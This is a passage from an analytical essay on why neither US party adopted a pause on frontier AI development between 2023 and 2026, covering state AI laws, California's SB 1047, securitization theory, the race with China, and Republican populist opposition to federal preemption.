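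In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The parties now disagreed about AI, but their dispute was over a reporting rule packaged with civil rights policy. Neither party's 2024 platform called for a pause, so neither party meets the first test of a partisan home. Congress never voted on a pause in 2023 or 2024, so party discipline on the issue can't be measured.

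### What state legislators did before the letter

Research on the states helps explain why AI had stayed out of party politics for so long. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) combined a survey of state legislators with a study of four episodes of state AI regulation. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. The survey covered what legislators knew about AI, how they weighed its risks and benefits, which policies they favored and whom they would listen to.

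Respondents from both parties agreed on the broad questions. Sixty-five percent of all respondents thought it better to start regulating now than to wait. Given a choice between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address. But the sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed a real gap of ten or fifteen points between the parties.

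The partisan gaps were larger on more specific questions. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Fifty-one percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

For the case studies, Jacobson and her colleagues read testimony and voting records on the following laws.

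| State and year | What the law did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required employers to get candidates' consent before AI reviewed their video interviews | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Added reporting on applicants' race for some employers that use AI | Some Republicans opposed |
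| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their use of AI in pricing and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Bipartisan, with Republicans split |

They identify four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can set the parties against each other or, if handled differently, keep them together.

Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that there was any racial bias to correct, and one witness called the problem theoretical. The Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement, stressed that nobody could see inside the "black box", and won every vote. The parties had argued about race for decades, but transparency was a new problem that neither party owned.

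Illinois legislators readily agreed that employers should notify job candidates and ask for consent. When the state added reporting on race two years later, some Republicans considered the reporting too much of a burden on small businesses, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions.

Ten insurance associations testified against Colorado's insurance bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The next year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and only two witnesses, both from the security technology business, opposed it. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

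A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and familiar solutions around a field such as education or policing. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which moved it partly out of the policing subsystem, where the parties already had fixed positions.

Jacobson and her colleagues call the deliberate use of this last possibility "subsystem shopping", in which campaigners try to change which field of policy people think an issue belongs to. In the better-known practice of venue shopping, campaigners choose between institutions, such as a court and a legislature. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The testimony interested legislators who had opposed the bill, and the bill became a measure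 about government use of AI instead of criminal justice.

A powerful trade group for companies that insure bail also helped draft the bill, because its members lose business when courts use software to release defendants without bail. AI developers had not yet organized much lobbying in the states. Jacobson and her colleagues expected both conditions to change, and they suspected that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step, and Republicans may have accepted them to prevent stronger ones.

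These findings apply to a pause only indirectly. The survey came almost a year before ChatGPT and more than a year before the pause letter, no Californian legislator took part, and the case studies left out bills that failed. Colorado's moratorium shows that a halt need not produce a party-line vote, but it stopped public agencies from buying a product and left companies free to build it. A pause on frontier AI would address a new problem, loss of control, which neither party owned in 2023. It would also be almost the most restrictive policy available against a private industry, and on this evidence Republican support would weaken first for policies of that kind.

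### SB 1047

California legislators tried to impose binding safety rules on AI developers in 2024, and the opposition that mattered came from Democrats. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco who later ran for Congress, introduced SB 1047 that February. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. Like the Senate frameworks, the bill would have let companies keep training larger models if they took precautions.

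The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed an amended version in August by about three to one. Democrats held more than three quarters of the seats in each chamber, so they must have cast most of the votes for it. Labor unions, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, supported the bill, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Musk, by then a Trump supporter, also endorsed it.

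Prominent California Democrats in Washington opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Eight of the state's House Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Lofgren, whose district is in Silicon Valley, thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical catastrophes and too little on present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it.

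OpenAI said that the bill would drive talent out of California and that such rules should come from Washington. Meta and many investors warned that developers who publish their models for anyone to modify would be held responsible for what other people did with them. Start-up founders feared the same, although the cost threshold would have exempted nearly all of them. Wiener compromised in August, dropping a proposed state regulator and criminal penalties for lying about safety, and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

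Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message he argued that it regulated models by size and ignored how people used them, so it would miss a small model in a dangerous setting but cover a large one doing harmless work. He feared this would give the public "a false sense of security". The objection is reasonable but probably wasn't decisive, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill aimed at the largest developers, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference was that SB 53 required companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but did not forbid them to release a dangerous model. Newsom had begun his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. No public record establishes how much their lobbying influenced him.

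SB 1047 split California Democrats, with state legislators on one side and the governor and much of the congressional delegation on the other. The softer tool that survived fits the account given by Jacobson and her colleagues, though the triggers they describe concern fights between parties and apply less to a fight within one. California also provides little evidence of how Republicans would behave if their votes mattered, because they were too few to pass or block the bill.

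### Why neither party claimed the pause

One explanation is that AI was too new and mattered too little to voters. Hawley said at the 2023 hearing that it could not have happened a year earlier. When Gallup asked Americans in 2024 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any named AI. Petrocik's theory of issue ownership predicts that parties will neglect a subject like this. The Freeze campaign, by contrast, had put its question on ballots across the country within three years. Supporters of an AI pause had an impressive poll result but no comparable way to put pressure on politicians who ignored it.

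Licensing, liability for AI and reporting rules for frontier models were as new as the pause proposal, but politicians took them up. Blumenthal and Booker considered a pause and rejected it, giving reasons unrelated to voters' lack of interest.

This favors the other explanation, that both parties had reasons to avoid calling for a pause. Republicans wanted less regulation of business, and their 2024 platform treated even Biden's reporting rule as an obstacle to innovation. Democrats liked regulation more, but the Biden White House was relying partly on voluntary promises from AI companies, and Democrats governed California, where most of those companies had their headquarters. Members of both parties worried about China. Their worry about AI itself was probably sincere too, and it grew after leading researchers and executives signed a May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.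 It made them want rules that let AI development continue.

Low public interest still mattered because it let the parties avoid the pause at little electoral risk. No senator lost a seat over the pause, and Newsom could veto a popular safety bill without much fear of the next election. The two explanations predict different outcomes once voters start to care about AI. If the main obstacle was that the issue was new, one of the parties should adopt the pause. If the parties were avoiding it, they should compete for the same voters with milder proposals.

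## The race with China against the risk of catastrophe, 2023 to 2026

Senators who warned in 2023 that America's adversaries were moving ahead on AI could argue against a pause without claiming that AI was safe. In this race framing, national security requires the United States to build advanced AI before China does. Supporters of a pause rely on the catastrophic-risk framing, in which advanced AI threatens human survival or control. Both framings treat AI as a question of survival, but a government would speed up development if it accepted the first and slow or stop it if it accepted the second.

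### What securitization means

In their 1998 book *Security*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how claims of this kind work, a process they called securitization. A speaker with some authority tells an audience that something it values will not survive without measures that normal politics would rule out. The issue counts as securitized if the audience agrees; otherwise the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

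E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, gives the example of President François Hollande after the Paris attacks of November 2015. He told the French they were at war with an army of jihadists, and he ordered border controls and a state of emergency. The attacks were real, but Hollande could have described them as crimes. Securitization theorists study that choice of description and mostly leave others to judge the size of the danger.

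Scholars differ on how much securitisation requires. In a later definition that Stritzel (2007) quotes, Buzan and Wæver required a shared understanding that would "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". In the textbook version, the audience must also support the measures. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, uses the word more loosely, for moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to national security ones. The textbook version fits a pause best, because many people already share the campaigners' fear but no pause has been adopted.

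| | Race framing | Catastrophic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Presidents, defense commissions, some AI investors | AI scientists, safety groups, some heads of AI companies |
| Threatened object | The United States, or the "free world" | Humanity |
| Threat | China gaining the most capable AI | AI that nobody can control |
| Audience | Congress and American voters | Every government that could host frontier AI, and its public |
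| Exceptional measure | A crash program to build AI, with fewer rules in its way | A halt to work that private companies are free to do |

If the threat is uncontrollable AI, a pause is the remedy, because faster work increases the danger. But a pause is itself part of the danger if the threat is a Chinese lead, which gets worse with each month of delay.

Mild AI rules can be justified without the language of survival. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish talk of threats, which justifies exceptional action against an enemy, from talk of risks, which justifies precautions. They note that reporting rules like those in President Biden's 2023 order are standard in aviation and medicine. But they think a government that wanted to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably have to "securitize"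 AI first, by presenting it as a threat. A pause would be at least as drastic, so its supporters need the language of survival more than supporters of testing do. Even people who believe their warnings may still prefer testing to a pause.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 documents and statements from American government bodies, technical organizations and the press. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in its report. Passages about militarization made up about 11 percent of the coded material in that report and under 2 percent in Biden's order, while passages about regulation made up 3 percent and 20 percent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the difference followed the party in power, since most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term, but they had too few documents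 to tell. The bodies' different jobs could also explain it.

### Why a nation is easier to defend than humanity

Buzan and Waever (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, recall that they had always theorized that most security politics would take place between states. States easily come to see each other as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect all of humanity has trouble finding an audience. Buzan and Waever call attempts to win an audience on this larger scale macrosecuritization.

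A nation has a government, an army, a budget and voters who can punish a leader for failing to protect it, but nobody holds office on behalf of humanity. A nation also has rivals, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a clear rival strengthens a group's sense of identity. Humanity has no rival unless AI takes that role, and it is hard to see a chatbot that helps with homework as an enemy. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitization theory to human-level AI, similarly predicts that everyday commercial AI should be harder to present convincingly as a security threat than hypothetical future systems. People accept abstract threats more readily, it argues, because nothing in their experience contradicts them. That should help campaigners who talk about superintelligence, but also anyone who warns of a Chinese superintelligence, which is also hypothetical.

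Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in the Effective Altruism Forum memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, compares the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942 to 1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972), and AI since 2014. It argues that the outcome depends on whether the great powers reach a consensus, which becomes possible when leaders see the danger as one to humanity. When they see it as a danger to the nation, they fear their rivals more than the technology.

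He named three conditions that help determine which framing prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each framing are, and what leaders themselves believe. China's rise and Trump's views both favor the race framing. It is harder to tell which domestic groups are stronger, because in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies joined calls for a slower pace.

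Sears's explanation is close to circular, because a case counts as a failure when states do too little, and much of the evidence that national thinking prevailed comes from those same decisions. Scholars also disagree about what counts as success. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has failed so far, whereas Sears saw partial successes in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and in protecting the ozone layer. The treaties in those two areas restrained a danger without removing it, which is roughly what a temporary AI pause would do.

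*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, extends Sears's work on the bomb. Its author summarized the argument in a forum post, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. When scientists invented nuclear weapons, people disagreed about whether they endangered humanity. Harry Truman was only half persuaded that the weapons needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognized, governments had organized their defenses around the weapons and found them hard to give up. The author thinks AI may follow the same course. If so, a pause would be easiest to carry out before the danger is widely recognized, which is also when it is hardest to justify.

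### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of scientists.

The statement described a threat and what it endangered but proposed no measure, which made it easy to sign. The three executives had not signed the pause letter two months earlier, which did propose one, and they went on building larger models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe how the fear of AI escaping human control moved in this period from expert circles and science fiction to the forefront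 of public debate.

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on research and to meet again, but none agreed to stop any AI development. Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test AI models. In Sears's terms, this was probably the closest the great powers had come to agreeing that AI endangered everyone.

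Scientists went further than their governments in their warnings. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, Chinese and Western researchers warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". They asked for research and international governance, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify as the language of risk management. So even the people who spoke most plainly about extinction often asked for precautions that governments could take through normal politics.

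### From a "Manhattan Project" to "Whoever wins AI wins"

The case for racing China included a specific policy proposal. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China and dismissed proposals for a pause. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a program to develop artificial general intelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the commission's members, so the proposal can't be attributed to Republicans alone. Biden had also stressed keeping advanced AI technology from China.

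The Trump administration dropped most of the emphasis on safety that had balanced the race with China. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centers and exports of American AI to allies. The plan also provided for testing frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, and for research on how to control AI.

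On September 13, 2026, after leaders of the main AI companies had called for a slower pace, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that he reduced the stakes to one line, "Whoever wins AI wins", and summarizes his approach since his first day back in office as building faster, regulating less and beating China. Trump went further than the 2024 commission because he also denied the danger. A person can believe the technology is dangerous and still think the United States must win the race.

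Some people who fear a catastrophe have also adopted the language of national security. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They warned that AI could upset the balance of power and help terrorists build weapons. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would see it as a bid for dominance, and instead proposed deterrence, in which each country could sabotage another's attempt to pull ahead. Concern for national security can thus lead to restraint, though in this strategy the restraint depends on a threat to attack data centers.

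### How the race argument works against a pause

The race argument assumes that whoever builds the most capable AI first will control it and gain a lasting advantage. On that assumption, racing is the better choice for America whatever China does, because it avoids a loss if China races and secures a win if China pauses. The same reasoning applies to China, although both countries might prefer that neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A legislator who accepts the premise will think that an American pause helps China.

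Legislators can also use the race with China as cover for other motives. A member of Congress might oppose a pause because of donations from AI companies, jobs in the district or dislike of regulation, but national defense sounds better than any of these. Motives are hard to observe, but one partial test is whether a legislator supports policies that hurt both China and the AI industry, as someone who mainly wants to beat China should. Trump's record on such policies is mixed. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China.

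The administration's allies don't always invoke the race with China either. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 that they could slow down by themselves if they thought the frontier was moving too fast. Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, repeated the point and rejected an emergency moratorium, Basu reported. Their position is hard to reconcile with the race argument, because if slowing down would give China the lead, they should not be inviting two of the country's best laboratories to do it.

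Finally, the race ties the industry to defense. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The sums are small for such companies, but the contracts give military agencies a reason to want the next model and let the companies present themselves as part of national defense. Stopping the companies then begins to resemble canceling a weapon, which the House found hard to do with the MX missile.

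Security arguments can also favor caution. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears AI-designed biological weapons and limits what its own developers' models can do in biology. This would protect its own citizens, but it would make other countries safer too. Rules that protect a model from Chinese theft would also keep it from criminals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports urgent concern about catastrophic AI risks among 111 national security practitioners, although the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, supported the survey. These examples support testing, safeguards and secrecy, but a general halt to training is harder to defend on security grounds because it would also stop the work that defense officials want.

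### A treaty with Beijing

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, accepts that an American pause would be more convincing if China joined it. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026, he called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI development (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). His proposal answers the objection that a pause would mean surrendering to China, since neither country would stop alone.

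A treaty to pause AI would have to let each side check the other's compliance, which raises the same inspection problem as the Freeze did. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons and then helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which suggests that national decisions can lead to international ones. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge weapons program.

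Negotiators might also find that they mean different things by the same words. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which words appear close together in official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China. American texts tend to mention robustness and reliability near "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and it tends to appear near "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that governments are using the same terms to regulate different things. That is a bigger problem for a treaty about "AI safety" in general than for one that caps the computing power used in training. Published texts also don't reveal what either government would accept in private.

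The most immediate obstacle to the treaty is in Washington, because Trump would have to negotiate it and he had dismissed the danger two days before Sanders made his appeal.

### Cutting China off from chips

Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump, spoke after Sanders at the same event. He wanted the United States to first "quarantine" its AI from the Chinese Communist Party, by letting no chips or American technology go to China, and then regulate AI at home. If China can't keep up, the United States can adopt rules without losing the race. Bannon's plan doesn't require trusting Beijing, so it may appeal to Republicans who would reject a treaty.

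The idea that a larger lead should leave more room for caution has some theoretical support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In the same model, however, spending on safety could encourage companies to release immature systems sooner and so raise the risk.

The plan works only if the export controls hold, and the pause could last only until China caught up. Smuggled chips, better Chinese chips and stolen models would all shorten that time. A government that had told voters for years that the lead was vital might also be unwilling to give it up for a pause. In the late 1950s many American officials believed in a "missile gap" that favored the Soviet Union, and that belief sped up the American buildup although the United States was ahead. Beliefs about who leads in AI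 may have a similar effect. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 percent of adults thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was, and people who think their country is already behind are unlikely to think it is safe to wait.

Bannon's quarantine would also make Sanders's treaty harder to negotiate. It might give China a reason to bargain, but it would cut the contacts between companies and scientists through which each country could learn what the other was building.

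### A race that nobody wins

Other supporters of a pause reject the premise that the winner would control what it had built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on superintelligence, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except for the top one, where the ladder explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top. On this view, "Whoever wins AI wins" is false, and it makes no difference which country reaches the top first.

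This would be the strongest of the replies if political leaders believed it, because racing would then be against the national interest. It is weaker if they are unsure. Suppose a president thinks there is a one-in-five chance of catastrophe and expects China to build the system regardless. An American pause would then leave much of the danger in place and give up the advantage of winning the race if things went well. If China would stop too, a pause would remove most of the danger. The argument therefore supports a joint halt better than a lone one, but a joint halt raises Sanders's problem of verification again. A lone pause could still help if Chinese companies depended heavily on copying American advances, since they would then slow down as well.

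*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* draws another difficulty with the ladder from the history of nuclear deterrence. Even people who believe in the explosion may judge that the next rung is probably safe. A politician with a few years left in office may take that risk, and later politicians will do the same until one of them is wrong.

### Whether voters accept the race framing

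When pollsters ask voters to choose between stricter AI rules and the lead over China, most choose the rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on two surveys of registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, one of 2,299 people in March 2025 and one of 2,702 in April 2026. In 2025, a majority in each party wanted stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive globally. The 2026 question mentioned potentially ceding the lead to China, and a majority of voters still preferred stricter rules. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans favored it than opposed it.

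Swartz gives no percentages for these questions, so the majorities may be narrow or wide. Because the wording changed between the surveys, we also can't tell whether Republicans grew warier of regulation. Most of the 2025 respondents supported slowing China's progress in AI, so they wanted to keep the lead too. They seem to have accepted that there is a race, but not that it rules out regulation.

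Democratic and Republican voters are much further apart on working with other countries on AI regulation than on safeguards, which is a problem for a pause that depends on a treaty. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, 2026, with a margin of error of three points, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49 percent wanted it to act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, six in ten Republicans favored acting independently, and independents split evenly. But when the choice was between protecting the public and promoting innovation, 80 percent chose protection, including 77 percent of Republicans.

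The answers depend heavily on what a question sets against what:

- **Leadership alone.** In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, without mentioning a cost. Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, with Republicans at 54 percent and Democrats at 34 percent.
- **Rules against speed, without China.** A Gallup survey from September 2025, which Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) summarizes, found 80 percent in favor of rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Support was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans.
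- **Limits, with China named.** America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66 percent preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Support softened when the question raised the prospect of China leading the world in AI, but rapid development remained a minority position.
- **A deal on American terms.** ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 750 Republican voters in May about Trump sitting down with China to "force them to agree to American rules" on AI. Seventy-seven percent were in favor.

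Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the ARI poll, lobbies for AI regulation, and the wording of its question encourages Republicans to say yes. Even so, the gap between its result and the Fox News split suggests that many Republicans dislike the word "coordination" more than an agreement with China. In the same ARI poll, 81 percent said the government should be able to delay a model's release if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat. Such a delay is a kind of halt, and the security language seems to have made it easy to accept.

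None of these questions is about a pause on training, and none tells respondents that China would certainly take the lead, as opponents of a pause say it would. A harder test would be to ask respondents whether the United States should stop training more capable AI while China continues, and then whether it should stop if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped.

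## Republican populists and cross-party alliances, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, House Republicans voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The measure would have overridden state laws, which is called preemption, without setting a federal AI standard to replace them. It was a short passage in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed the House 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the passage and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

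The measure known as a moratorium would have halted AI regulation and let AI development continue. The fight over it drew in Republican populists, the politicians and broadcasters who claim to defend ordinary people against powerful companies. They were the most likely allies in the governing party for a pause on AI development, though most wanted something milder.

### The 99–1 vote

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, supported the moratorium, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Supporters argued that fifty sets of state rules would burden start-ups and help China. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, and Steve Bannon campaigned against it on his show.

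Senate rules let a budget bill pass by simple majority only if its provisions affect the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee still had reasons to object. Her state had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and she had worked for years with Richard Blumenthal on a bill to protect children online. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted state laws on both subjects. But the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and she withdrew her support the next day, saying the measure could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

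Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

The vote count exaggerates how many Republicans cared. Republicans held 53 seats and the other 47 senators were opposed, so four defectors were enough to defeat the moratorium. Once its defeat was certain, nobody gained by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Trump wanted the whole bill on his desk by July 4, and dropping a disputed passage made that easier. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quotes a more flattering explanation from Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat: "People want AI, but they want to be protected from abuse."

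In Kriesi's terms, this was a reactive win, because a few senators blocked a new federal rule. A pause would have to be a proactive win, since it would require a new rule.

### Preemption returns

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass the moratorium, using the annual defense bill. Everett (2025) reported in *AI regulation delays plague Congress* that Trump failed to get it into the bill because it divided his party. "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium," Josh Hawley said. "We should be doing something, though."

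Trump signed an executive order on December 11 to pressure states over their AI laws, since a president can't repeal state laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered "onerous". It also threatened to withhold broadband money from states on that list.

In March 2026, Republicans in several conservative states wanted to pass AI safety bills but were holding back for fear of angering the White House, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, still wanted states to keep their powers until strong federal legislation existed, and compared a lack of regulation to "the wild west", according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The Associated Press article *Just months after Trump warned states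 not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reported that by June lawmakers of both parties were regulating it despite the president's warning.

The White House also sent Congress a four-page framework in March. It proposed to protect children from harm and consumers from the cost of data centers, and to replace state laws with a national standard. According to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), Blackburn was in touch with the White House about her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which expanded on the framework and which she said would "codify the President's agenda". She therefore seems to have objected in 2025 less to preemption itself than to preemption without federal protections for children and artists.

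In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that proposed trading preemption for safety rules. It would override state laws on AI development for three years and require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing risk, including the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

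### Investors and populists in one party

The investors wanted to build quickly under one light national rule. The populists' voters would pay the electricity bills, worried about their jobs and had children using chatbots. Both groups had supported Trump, but the investors had better access to him. AI and technology companies paid millions to settle his lawsuits over their content decisions, gave money for his White House ballroom and often attended dinners in the West Wing, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House rebuffed Republican lawmakers each time they tried to constrain the industry over job losses or child safety.

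In November 2025, Bannon and the broadcasters Tucker Carlson and Laura Loomer warned that Republicans would lose the 2026 election because of Trump's support for AI, according to Good Morning America's *Inside MAGA's growing fight to stop Trump's AI revolution* (2025).

Some polling supported their position. Michael Toscano, of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, told NOTUS that Trump voters opposed blocking state AI laws "by a wide margin". NPR cited a Vanderbilt University poll in which more Republicans than Democrats favored regulating AI. These polls explain why so few senators wanted to defend the moratorium, but they measure support for regulation, not a pause.

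### What each of them wants

The populists' demands differ a good deal more than their speeches do.

| Person | Demand | Main reasons | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, senator from Missouri | Federal evaluation of advanced models, liability for harm, limits on chatbots for children | Workers, children, human dignity, distrust of large companies | Regulation, including a testing rule |
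| Steve Bannon, broadcaster | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees; no American AI technology for China | Distrust of technology "oligarchs", rivalry with China | A superintelligence ban |
| Marsha Blackburn, senator from Tennessee | National rules that protect children and artists | Children, musicians' livelihoods | Ordinary regulation |
| Byron Donalds, Trump's choice for governor of Florida | State rules on minors, parents' rights and people's likenesses | State powers | Ordinary regulation |
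| Mike Rogers, Senate nominee in Michigan | Slower development while government catches up | The AI companies' own warnings | A slowdown close to a pause, with no length or mechanism |

Donalds is the clearest example of someone defending state powers for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. The Washington Examiner's *Byron Donalds voices rare disagreement with Trump on AI policy* quotes him doubting that good policy could get through the Senate. He also guessed that Trump was mostly worried about California, and had some sympathy with that concern.

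Hawley's reasons are the most developed. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, he declines to be "for" or "against" AI and proposes to judge it by whether it respects each person's dignity, honors "the sanctity of labor" and puts the poor first. He borrows C.S. Lewis's argument in *The Abolition of Man* that what people call the conquest of nature ends as the conquest of some men by other men. On this view, the danger is that a few companies will rule everyone else, which could happen even if AI always obeyed its owners. A pause would postpone that danger, but antitrust law, taxes or public ownership might address it better. Hawley's concern about who holds power therefore overlaps with the pause campaigners' fear of losing control, but it does not lead to the same policy.

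He also has more everyday complaints. In January 2026 he called it "crazy stuff" that chatbots were challenging people's religious beliefs and said higher power bills from data centers were "not speculative", according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026).

### Hawley's bills with Blumenthal

Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023. Over the next two years they introduced several narrower bills. One, from July 2025, would prohibit companies from training AI on personal or copyrighted data without consent, as PYMNTS's *White House, Senators Offer Contrasting Plans for AI Development* (2025) reported. This would restrict training directly and might slow it, but a company that paid for its data could still build as powerful a model as it liked. Their GUARD Act would keep AI companions away from children.

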